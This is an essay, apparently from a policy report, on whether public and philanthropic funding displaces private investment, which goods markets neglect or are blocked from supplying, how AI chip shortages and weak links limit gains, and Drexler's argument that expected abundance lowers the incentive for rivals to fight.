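Economists have studied whether displacement is closer to 10 or 90 per cent mainly by looking at what companies do when a government pays for research.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) studied small companies that applied for energy research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the number of awards. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were probably very similar, so later differences between them likely came from the grant. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), used applications from 7,436 companies. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, and of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 per cent.

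Awarding 100 grants, at a total cost of $15 million, led to about nine more companies with venture capital. If the grants had merely replaced private money, the winners would have needed investors less than the unsuccessful applicants did. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, report the same nine-point increase from the published version of the paper, along with a rise of at least 30 per cent in patents weighted by how often others cite them.

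Howell thinks the money worked by paying for prototypes. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a mark of quality. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wants to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. Its chief executive told Howell that the tests helped the company raise $1.6 million from investors that November.

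Winners could then apply for a second grant of $1 million. Howell's summary of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that this grant had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. By that stage many of the strongest companies had found investors, and just over half of those with venture capital did not apply. The comparison between the two grants supports part of the market argument, because public money made a large difference before investors were willing to commit and little difference afterwards.

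Howell's method can't rule out that investors who backed winners might otherwise have backed other energy companies, and she did not measure total venture investment in energy. She did find that winning companies did not seem to harm the losing ones. But an older study by Wallsten found that grants under the wider federal programme crowded out companies' own research spending, according to Howell's slides for the National Academies. Wallsten compared 367 companies that won grants with 90 that did not.

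### Evidence from medicine and defence

A company might drop a medical research project because a university has begun the same work with public money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the world. Each institute funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the funding cutoff than others, and so receive a windfall. The study compared company patenting in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

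They counted all company patents related to an area, including those that did not cite any NIH research. If companies had abandoned one project for every project the public money made possible, the total would have stayed the same. Instead, an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.3, but a simpler comparison that did not rely on the windfalls gave 3.6 and a narrower range. Neither estimate shows whether companies cut their own spending. Public research may make company research more productive, so patents could rise even if company spending fell.

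These benefits are also hard to target and slow to arrive. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. Of the grants NIH awarded from 1980 to 1985, ten years later only a fifth had produced research relevant to a patent. A funder preparing for changes in the next few years could therefore pay for excellent medical research, displace no private investment and still get the results too late.

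Defence spending offers a different test, because governments often increase it for reasons unrelated to any industry's commercial prospects. After the attacks of 11 September, American defence research rose from 0.45 per cent of national income in 2001 to 0.59 per cent in 2008, and the increase mattered far more to aerospace than to textiles. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes like this to estimate how public research funding affected 26 industries in 26 countries. When governments gave an industry's companies 10 per cent more for research, the companies increased their own research spending by about 5 per cent the following year, an effect economists call crowding in, the opposite of displacement. The version published in 2025 puts the increase at 5 to 6 per cent.

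The effect in dollars is much less certain. Using averages across their data, Moretti and colleagues calculate that an extra public dollar leads to $6 of private research. But a 5 per cent increase is worth more dollars in industries with larger private research budgets. In American aerospace, where public and private research budgets were of similar size, they estimate an increase of about 64 cents per public dollar. In separate data on French companies, one euro led to about €0.85, with a wide margin of error. All of these figures imply that public funding increased private research rather than displacing it, but the largest is about nine times the smallest.

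The economists also found that public research in one country tended to increase company research in the same industry abroad. Research that companies paid for themselves had no such effect, and in some comparisons it discouraged foreign competitors. One possible explanation is that governments may require the researchers they fund to publish. A foundation that pays for a company's secret project may therefore not get the results that economists have found for public research.

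### When the money goes into pay

More spending on research does not always produce more research, because most of the money goes on salaries and there are few spare scientists to hire at short notice. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose skills are useful for defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on his study, notes that mining and civil engineers did not get similar rises.

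Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If an evaluation credits a programme with 100 new projects, the true number may be between 67 and 77. Companies without grants also lose out, because they have to pay their engineers more. If public spending raises electrical engineers' pay, for instance, a computer maker that receives no government money may do less research.

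For the same reason, some of the apparent crowding in could be companies paying higher salaries for the same research. Moretti and colleagues checked for this. In simple comparisons, research jobs rose by more than researchers' pay, which suggests that companies could recruit from other industries or from abroad. But when the economists used defence spending to isolate cause and effect, most of their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

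### Public research and growing markets

Another possibility is that public research and commercial activity make each other more productive. Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2012), in *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies*, collected about 73,000 energy patents from 1970 to 2009. Patenting had risen sharply in the last decade of that period even though research budgets had hardly grown. They found that they could explain the pattern with two quantities, total public research to date (R) and total production to date (C):

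patents to date = constant × R^α × C^β

The exponents α and β, which measure how strongly patents respond to each quantity, were 0.22 and 0.41 for solar power. Doubling total public research alone would be associated with about 16 per cent more patents, doubling total production alone with about 33 per cent more, and doubling both with about 55 per cent more. Because the two effects multiply, a given increase in public research is associated with more new patents when the market is large than when it is small. In nuclear fission, which lacked a growing market, patenting stayed low even though governments continued to spend heavily on research.

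This is some evidence against the view that outside effort is wasted once companies arrive. But it comes from fitting a curve to historical data, and a close fit is easier to achieve than it looks because totals to date can only rise. For wind power, the best fit used production three or four years later, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. The growth of the solar and wind markets also depended heavily on public policy. Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, found only half of the pattern in 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Industries innovated more after a surge of invention in the fields they drew on, but growing demand did not seem to have the same effect.

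### How far the findings carry over to AI

The energy grants worked because young companies were short of money, whereas the largest AI companies are short of chips. In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the memory maker Micron that they would buy as much as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to people cited in a Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the big cloud companies would invest more if they could get the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which the most powerful AI chips need, as effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027.

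When chip factories are already making all they can, displacement is close to 100 per cent. If a funder buys 10,000 chips, other buyers get about 10,000 fewer, and AI as a whole moves no faster. The purchase can still change how the chips are used. If chips that would have been used to choose advertisements train household robots instead, robotics gains. Displacement therefore depends on how broadly we define the field. A funder who cares about one technology should ask how much less other people will do on that technology, rather than on AI in general.

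Shortages also ease with time. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a forecast that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will expand its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, from around 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026. The article still predicts that demand will keep pace. High prices encourage suppliers to build, so extra demand may eventually lead to more chips, but a $20 million grant is far too small to influence whether anyone builds a factory.

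Small companies are in a worse position because the largest buyers have long-term contracts. Jon Peddie Research's *Begging for chips* argues that start-ups designing AI chips get whatever manufacturing capacity is left, a disadvantage that capital alone cannot fix. A grant to such a company might produce an excellent design that no factory has room to make. The wave-power company in Howell's study, by contrast, needed money for tests and could run them once it was funded.

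Goolsbee's findings probably apply to AI researchers, since it takes years to train one and many companies want them. The internet boom is a precedent, since computer scientists' pay rose by 12 to 15 per cent relative to engineers' between 1995 and 2000 (National Academies, *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments*, 2018). If AI systems take over more of the research, the shortage of people may matter less and the shortage of chips more. Forethought expects that decisions about who gets to use computing power will increasingly determine which applications advance fastest.

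The percentage from the defence study would give implausible results for AI. Suppose governments spent $1 billion a year on AI research and companies spent $725 billion. An extra $100 million of public money would be a 10 per cent increase, and companies would respond by raising their own spending by 5 per cent, or more than $36 billion. That would be unlikely even if there were spare chips to buy, and there are none. The industries that Moretti and colleagues studied had a more typical balance of public and private spending, and companies in them could usually find more equipment and staff if they were willing to pay.

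Companies that make household robots are more like the energy companies Howell studied than developers of the largest AI models are. In other slides for the National Academies, Howell reports that the grants had a larger effect on hardware companies than on software companies, and the largest effect on the youngest firms. Her earlier draft also found that the grants helped less when venture capital was plentiful, so a popular field like robotics may need them less than wave power did. The foundation's $20 million would pay for about 133 prototypes at $150,000 per grant. If the grants helped robot companies as much as they helped the companies in Howell's study, about twelve more robot companies would find investors.

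## What profit leaves undone: neglected goods, and goods blocked by rules and bottlenecks

If investors funded a dozen more robot companies, those companies would still decide which robots to build, and they would probably start with the ones people can afford. Economists distinguish the direction of innovation, meaning which technologies get developed, from its overall pace. "Abundance" can mean robots, malaria vaccines, flats or power lines, and companies have better reasons to supply some of these than others. Some goods attract little research because nobody expects to be paid for them. Others would be profitable, but a rule or a shortage keeps companies from supplying enough.

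### How profit steers research

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, explained in a series of papers from 1998 onwards how profit influences the direction of innovation. An inventor who can pursue only one of two improvements will compare what each would earn. In simplified form:

relative profit = (relative price of what the improvements help to produce) × (relative number of users)

High prices and large markets both encourage research, but they can favour different products. If nurses are scarce, nursing is expensive, so a tool that lets each nurse do more is worth a lot per nurse. But if there are ten times as many shop assistants, a tool for them has ten times as many users. Acemoglu showed that the outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. If they can switch easily, scarcity doesn't raise the price much, so research goes to the larger market; otherwise,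 it tends to go to relieving the scarcity.

Users count in this calculation only if someone will pay for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that two vaccines would cost the same to develop and would each protect 10 million people a year. One prevents a mild illness in people who would pay $100 each, so its market is worth $1 billion a year. The other prevents a deadly illness in people who can pay $2 each, so its market is worth $20 million a year. Companies will develop the vaccine for the mild illness. Fist and colleagues cite a list by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, of medical technologies that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. It includes better malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Trefethen thinks all of them are achievable but none is likely to be available within five years.

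Companies may also neglect a product that takes too long to test, even if rich customers would gladly buy it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this in cancer drugs. American regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients are expected to survive longer. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded the three-year trial for patients whose cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a public body, funded the 18-year trial for patients with early, localised cancer.

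An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, well before they can sell it. A company might have 17 years to sell the drug without competition after a three-year trial, but only two after an 18-year trial. This biases companies toward drugs that need only short trials, and managers who care too much about short-term results would make the bias worse.

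The registry that Budish and colleagues used, which covers 1973 to 2011, lists more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had come back, nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread and just over 6,000 for localised cancers. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

These counts alone don't prove that companies neglect slow research. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and any sensible funder would prefer quick results, all else being equal. The economists ran two tests to check. For some cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that a treatment is working, such as a change in blood counts. Among those cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that long trials, rather than a lack of ideas, were the obstacle. The economists also compared private trials with public ones. Both were rarer for cancers with longer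 survival times, but the decline was significantly steeper for private trials.

They estimate the loss at 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, worth about $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The figure depends on assumptions about how much extra research companies would have done and how well it would have worked. The evidence on prevention is more direct. Regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six either relied on a surrogate endpoint or had publicly funded trials.

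### Paying before the product exists

A government or charity can change these incentives by promising to buy a product if someone makes it, which economists call an advance market commitment. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries.

It solves a problem of bargaining as well as poverty. A company has to build a vaccine factory before it can sell a dose. Once the factory exists, buyers can press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, because the company would rather accept that price than leave the factory idle. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none at all.

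Under the pneumococcal scheme, companies promised to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and donors added $3.50 to each of the early doses. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each company to $225 million from the donors. That would top up about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each had promised. The average price over the ten years would be about $4.25 a dose.

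In 2020, Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who had helped design such commitments, reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. There was no comparison group, and some of these children would have been vaccinated anyway. But coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate nearly five years sooner than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

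GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the donors made their promise, so the money mostly paid for factories and early delivery. It is much less certain that a commitment can bring about a product that is still far off, because donors have to describe the product years before anyone knows what is possible. If the description is too loose, they may have to buy something mediocre, and if it is too strict, nobody will try to meet it.

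During the COVID-19 pandemic, even the richest governments paid too little for faster vaccine production. Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that the capacity to make three billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. The first factories account for most of that value, but capacity for another billion courses a year would still have been worth $576 to $989 per course.

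The gap is so large because a manufacturer earns little by being quick. If a company doubles its factory, it can vaccinate a country in six months instead of a year, but it sells the same number of doses. Most of the benefit of finishing six months earlier goes to people who avoid infection and businesses that can reopen. Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme, achieved some of that speed by combining guaranteed purchases with simpler regulation. Fist and colleagues credit it with a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal.

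Household robots have less of this problem, because most of the benefit of getting one a year early goes to the family that pays for it.

### Steering technology towards workers

Companies may also favour inventions that replace workers over inventions that make workers more valuable. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) ask when a society should try to change that choice. In their model, competing companies choose whichever technology produces the most, and people live on what their labour and property earn. They compare this outcome with the choice of a planner who can influence technology but can't move money between people.

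Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can develop one of two machines. A cleaning robot would raise the income of its owners by $14 billion and lower the income of low-paid cleaners by $4 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. A device that guides unskilled workers through difficult repairs would bring its owners $5 billion and those workers $3 billion, a net gain of $8 billion. The market would choose the robot, but a planner would choose the repair device if a dollar did at least 1.3 times as much good for a low-paid worker as for an owner, and few people would dispute that it does.

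If the government can tax and pay benefits without any waste, the robot becomes the better choice. The government could build it, take $7 billion from the owners, make up the cleaners' loss and still give low-paid workers the $3 billion they would have gained from the repair device. The owners would keep $7 billion, which is $2 billion more than they would have earned from the device. Steering is therefore a substitute for redistribution, and a costly one where redistribution works well. *Steering Technological Progress*, an updated analysis by Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), finds that steering brings larger benefits where safety nets are less efficient. Those benefits grow at first as machines reduce the value of labour, but past a certain point steering can no longer do much for wages, and redistribution becomes the better policy.

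It isn't always obvious which inventions help workers. If workers and machines depend on each other, which the economists think is the more realistic case, a planner who wants higher wages should improve the machines rather than the workers' own productivity. Better machines make workers relatively scarce, which raises their pay, whereas making each worker more productive is like adding more workers. And if people won't buy much more of a product when it gets cheaper, higher productivity means fewer jobs making it.

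In the 2021 paper, a planner can also raise the real incomes of poorer people by concentrating on the goods that take up more of their budgets. This supports technology that makes food, rent and heating cheaper, but it gives little support to a $10,000 household robot, at least until the price falls a long way. However, most families do their own laundry, so a robot that did it for them would eliminate fewer jobs than one designed for hotels.

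In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests that governments could tax labour less, since taxes now encourage companies to replace people with machines. They could also assess research proposals for their likely effects on jobs, and give workers a say in which technology their employers adopt. He contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with intelligent assistants that help less-skilled people do complex work.

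The usual objection is that governments are bad at choosing technologies. Officials know less about an industry than the people who work in it, and companies will lobby for money whatever their product does. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* reports that Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, favours government support for green industry. He believes such policies have clearly worked in Japan, South Korea and China, but that businesses and politicians in many countries have a reputation for gaming them.

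Steering technology towards helping workers may be harder still, because an official would have to predict an invention's effect on wages as well as whether it will work. Korinek and Stiglitz cite satellite navigation as an invention that helps workers, because it lets people who don't know a city drive for a living. But it also takes away the advantage of a taxi driver who spent years learning the streets, and driverless cars rely on it too. Slowing down driverless cars would also deprive passengers of any benefits they might have brought.

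This objection is weaker against lower taxes on labour, which change what is profitable for every company without anyone having to judge a particular invention. It is strongest against reviewing research proposals one by one. A foundation that tried to choose inventions that help workers would know no more than an official, though it would be risking its own money.

### Permits, zoning and weak administration

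Research would do little for goods that companies already know how to make and want to sell. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that the United States has largely chosen its shortages. Over several decades, they write, governments added rules and procedures to prevent particular harms, and together these made it slow and expensive to build homes, railways and clean energy.

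One example is Tahanan, a block of 145 small flats for formerly homeless people in San Francisco. It took about three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a flat, while similar projects in the area often took twice as long and cost far more. A state law sped up its approval. Private donors paid for the construction, which freed the builders from many of the conditions that come with public money. Money with fewer conditions can therefore sometimes help overcome obstruction. But donors can't pay for all of a city's housing, and Tahanan still needed the state law.

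The Niskanen Center finds two main causes behind most of the cases the abundance movement raises. Insiders may twist rules to keep out competitors, as homeowners do when they oppose new building that might lower their property values. Or a government may have adopted so many procedures that it can't carry out its own projects. The remedies differ, because insiders will fight to keep a rule that benefits them, whereas an overloaded permit office may only need more staff and fewer forms.

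Comparing a good's price with its cost can help distinguish a blocked good from a neglected one. Suppose a flat costs $400,000 to build, including the land and a normal profit, but sells for $900,000. Builders would ordinarily keep adding flats until the price came down. If the gap lasts for years, something is probably blocking them. A malaria vaccine is a neglected good, because its buyers can't pay enough to cover the cost of developing it.

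Some rules that raise prices are justified. Environmental reviews can protect people who live near a pipeline, and fire regulations benefit tenants. Not everyone in the abundance movement wants more of everything, either. Markets supply alcohol and sports betting very well, but the Niskanen Center quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who points out that policies to make alcohol more abundant would be easy to design and harmful, and that the recent spread of legal sports betting seems to have done damage.

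The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that these companies use the language of abundance to obtain public subsidies and scarce electricity for their data centres. It cites an estimate that data centres' share of American energy use has doubled since 2018, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that their demand for power will grow by 160 per cent by 2030. Data centres also take up renewable energy that other customers could have used. In April 2025 the Trump administration issued an order to expand coal mining and gave the growth of data centres as a reason.

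This is weak evidence against Klein and Thompson's own programme, which would reduce the use of fossil fuels to almost nothing. AI Now describes the alliance between abundance advocates and supporters of fossil fuels as uneasy. But it has identified a real gap in the argument. When a government relaxes a rule, the benefit goes to whoever is ready to build and can pay the most, and they may not be the people the reformers meant to help. If a new power line takes four years instead of eight, but a data centre has already contracted for all the electricity it will carry, nearby households may not see lower bills. A funder who supports faster permits to reduce living costs should therefore also ask who is ready to use them.

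### Weak links

Suppose a power line takes six years to permit and two years to build. Robots that build twice as fast would cut the total from eight years to seven, and robots that could build it overnight would cut it to about six. Halving the permit time would cut it to five without any robots.

Economists call a step that holds back everything else a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the idea to estimate how much AI could speed up economic growth. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each task, total output is:

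output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1, which makes the tasks complements, like the engine and wheels of a car. Output can then never exceed the amount done of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes free and unlimited. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

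1 / output = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

The same arithmetic applies to the power line, where the times for each stage add up, and it shows why the benefits of automation arrive late. If a project has ten stages of a month each, making one stage instant speeds the project up by only 11 per cent. Making five instant doubles its speed, and making nine instant speeds it up tenfold. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American national income, so by the same formula unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

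Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity on tasks done by machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than on tasks done by people. They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and machines had only got better at what they already did, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. These estimates are preliminary and depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement".

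Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast the remaining tasks are automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest case Jones considers, because it assumes automation will come sooner. If that forecast is right, weak links would delay abundance by years rather than decades.

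In an early test from software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing code and collaborating on it. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

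| Stage | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | more than 1,600 per cent |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180 per cent |
| Projects worked on | 50 per cent |
| Releases of finished software | 30 per cent |

Most of the gain disappears between writing the code and releasing the product, because people still have to review changes and decide what is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows, so the two are even stronger complements than in the example above.

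The study also covered four large app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger. People may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to write a lot of code, which could bias the results, although the matching and several other checks should limit this.

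Weak links don't by themselves defeat the argument for leaving abundance to the market, because bottlenecks are expensive and whoever relieves one can make a lot of money. If code review is holding up software, companies will pay for tools that review code, and some of the agents in the study already do part of that work. The argument fails where a high price can't bring more supply, as with power line approvals, because the officials who grant them don't earn more when the queue gets longer.

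Electricity for data centres combines both situations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had enough chips but too few powered buildings to put them in. The next month PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states, held an auction to secure enough generating capacity for the year beginning in June 2027. The auction fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its target, mainly because of expected demand from data centres, even though the price reached the maximum that the rules allowed. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations under 15-year contracts.

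Companies this rich can get around some obstacles. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. A developer of cheap flats who needs a grid connection can't afford to do that. When a bottleneck is hard to remove, the buyers with the most money get the limited supply, and ordinary goods may become scarcer while AI advances.

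Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could bring dangers sooner even as they hold back the benefits, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link.

### Which kinds of plenty the market argument covers

AI will probably widen the gap between what markets supply quickly and what they don't. Fist and colleagues expect it to advance fastest in fields like protein design, where there is plenty of data and people can check answers quickly and put them to use. They contrast this with useful work that companies have little reason to do, such as automatically repeating published experiments to find out which results are reliable.

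Fist and colleagues also list obstacles that better AI won't remove. Many useful scientific datasets are locked away in government agencies, sometimes on outdated computer systems. Researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and those who lead projects spend almost half their time on paperwork. New drugs can spend years in an approval process that they consider needlessly burdensome, though some of that time is needed to gather evidence that the drugs are safe. An AI system might design a thousand promising drugs to prevent cancer in a week, but each would still need a trial lasting many years, during which its patent would be running out.

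The argument for leaving abundance to the market is therefore convincing for some goods and weak for others:

| Good | Main obstacle | Does the market argument apply? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robots and consumer software | Technical difficulty | Yes, apart from early prototypes | Small grants before investors commit |
| Vaccines for poor countries | Buyers can't pay enough | No | Advance purchase commitments |
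| Drugs that prevent cancer | Trials use up the life of the patent | No | Public trials and earlier measures of success |
| Spare vaccine capacity | Makers earn little from speed | No | Payment for capacity before it is needed |
| Tools that raise the pay of low-paid workers | Makers ignore most of the gain in wages | Partly | Lower taxes on labour, or better redistribution |
| Housing and power lines | Permits, zoning and weak administration | Yes for money, no for political effort | New rules and more capable public offices |

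A technology's category can change. Household robots could move into the last row if cities banned them from shared buildings, and a cheap, quick test for early cancer could make prevention profitable.

A foundation that wanted abundance for its own sake could probably find a better use for $20 million than household robots, such as research into whether an early sign in the blood reliably predicts who will survive a particular cancer. If regulators accepted the sign as a surrogate endpoint, every company working on that cancer could run shorter trials and sell its discoveries under patent for longer. The research might find no reliable sign, but if a year of life is valued at $100,000, the grant would pay for itself by saving 200 years of life. Budish and colleagues estimate that a single year's patients lose 890,000 years of life because trials are slow.

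## Whether expected plenty makes rivals readier to compromise

Better cancer trials would be worth paying for even if they had no effect on war or any other transition risk. But some supporters of abundance also claim that rivals who expect to become very rich have less reason to fight. If they are right, a technology that promises large gains could deserve strategic attention even when companies already pay for it.

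### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has developed this claim furthest. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, he argued that AI could eventually multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, and that rivals who saw this coming would do better to share the gain than to fight over it. He set out the reasoning again in a 2024 essay with the same title. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto-preferred outcome leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" comes close to this, since almost everyone gains a great deal and almost nobody loses.

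When two countries divide a fixed total, one can gain only what the other loses. Modest growth barely changes this. If each country holds half a unit, the total grows by 50 per cent and one country takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. But if the total grows a thousandfold, the same 10 per cent share is 100 units, 200 times what that country had. At the usual 3.5 per cent a year, the world economy would need about two centuries to grow that much, so no leader has had to weigh such a gain in a single decision. Drexler thinks AI could make that growth happen within the period that leaders plan for.

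A greedy country would therefore be risking war and all its new wealth to make an enormous gain slightly larger. Drexler's essay *Don't Bet the Future* (2025) adds that pursuing global dominance is risky because nobody can be sure what AI systems will be able to do, on the battlefield or elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of fighting and sharing

Drexler illustrates the argument with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same satisfaction. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as satisfying as going from $100 million to $200 million.

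Suppose two rivals hold half a unit each. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If they fight, the winner ends up with the whole unit and the loser keeps a reserve of 0.05. To keep the sums simple, the example doesn't subtract that reserve from the winner's total. A leader will fight if the expected utility of fighting is higher than the utility of the peaceful share, which happens when the chance of losing is below this threshold:

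threshold = ln(winner's holding / peaceful share) / ln(winner's holding / loser's holding)

Without growth: ln(1 / 0.5) / ln(1 / 0.05) = 0.69 / 3.00 = 23 per cent

With thousandfold growth: ln(1,000 / 500) / ln(1,000 / 0.05) = 0.69 / 9.90 = 7 per cent

Victory is worth the same with or without growth, because it doubles what the winner would have had in peace. Growth makes defeat worse, since the loser still has only 0.05 and misses out on 500. A leader who expects the growth would have to be at least 93 per cent sure of winning, and if Drexler is right about AI, that confidence is hard to justify. Most of the effect comes from the first part of the growth. With a tenfold expansion, the leader would already have to be at least 87 per cent sure.

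The result depends heavily on the loser getting none of the new wealth. If the winner let the defeated country keep 5 per cent of the larger total, or 50 units, the threshold would go back up to 23 per cent however large the growth. Drexler admits in a footnote that logarithmic utility treats a doubling as equally valuable at any scale, whereas he thinks most people would be much keener to double an ordinary income than a vast fortune. This helps his case, because if satisfaction levels off faster, so that utility is minus one divided by holdings, the threshold falls from about 5 per cent without growth to about 1 in 20,000 with it.

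Linear utility has the opposite effect. If the thousandth unit is worth as much to a leader as the first, the leader will fight when the chance of winning is above 53 per cent without growth, or 50 per cent with it, so the prospect of plenty makes almost no difference. Few people value their own consumption this way, but governments and movements might, since a leader who wants to spread a faith or settle other planets could find a use for every extra unit.

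War might also prevent the growth altogether, for example by destroying the chip factories it depends on. With logarithmic utility, even a leader who was sure to win would choose peace if the war had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the total at one unit. With linear utility, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

Drexler also assumes that leaders make one decision about the whole expansion. If they look only as far as the next doubling, the threshold is 19 per cent, not much below the figure for a fixed total. A government that plans from one budget to the next might never see as much reason to compromise as he expects, even if the thousandfold growth eventually happened.

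### Rank, fear and disbelief

A positional good, such as rank or military superiority, is something people value because they have more of it than others. Growth can't supply more of it, because two countries can't both be the stronger one. Drexler points out that growth could preserve people's relative positions while ending poverty. In his talk he imagined billionaires who still came out on top and built starships, while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not a government that wants to overtake a country ahead of it. Drexler concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

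Suppose a leader has logarithmic utility but also cares about share, and values going from half of everything to all of it as much as a tenfold rise in wealth. The threshold for the risk this leader will accept is then 41 per cent without growth and 21 per cent with it. Plenty still halves the threshold, but only to about the level of a less ambitious leader without growth.

Fear of a rival's strength could weaken the argument more, because it affects even leaders who would be content with half. If a country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will attack and win, waiting is dangerous too. With thousandfold growth, that fear raises the risk of defeat the country would accept in striking first from 7 per cent to 26 per cent. Plenty strengthens the fear, because a country that expects to have more has more to lose if it is attacked. It also gives both sides more to spend on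 weapons.

Drexler's later summary of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He argues that resources threaten a neighbour only if someone uses them against it, and that AI could let countries quickly build enough defences to make attack pointless, provided each could check what the other was building. This may be possible, but it is separate from making goods cheap, and a country with such defences would be safer even without abundance.

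Leaders may also not believe the growth will happen. In 2018 Drexler said there was no overlap between the technologies that engineering and physics allow and those that serious people find credible. If a leader gives the thousandfold expansion only a 10 per cent chance, the threshold rises from 7 per cent to 19 per cent.

| Assumption | Threshold with a fixed total | Threshold with thousandfold growth |
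|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 0.05 | 23 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Loser keeps 5 per cent of the larger total | 23 per cent | 23 per cent |
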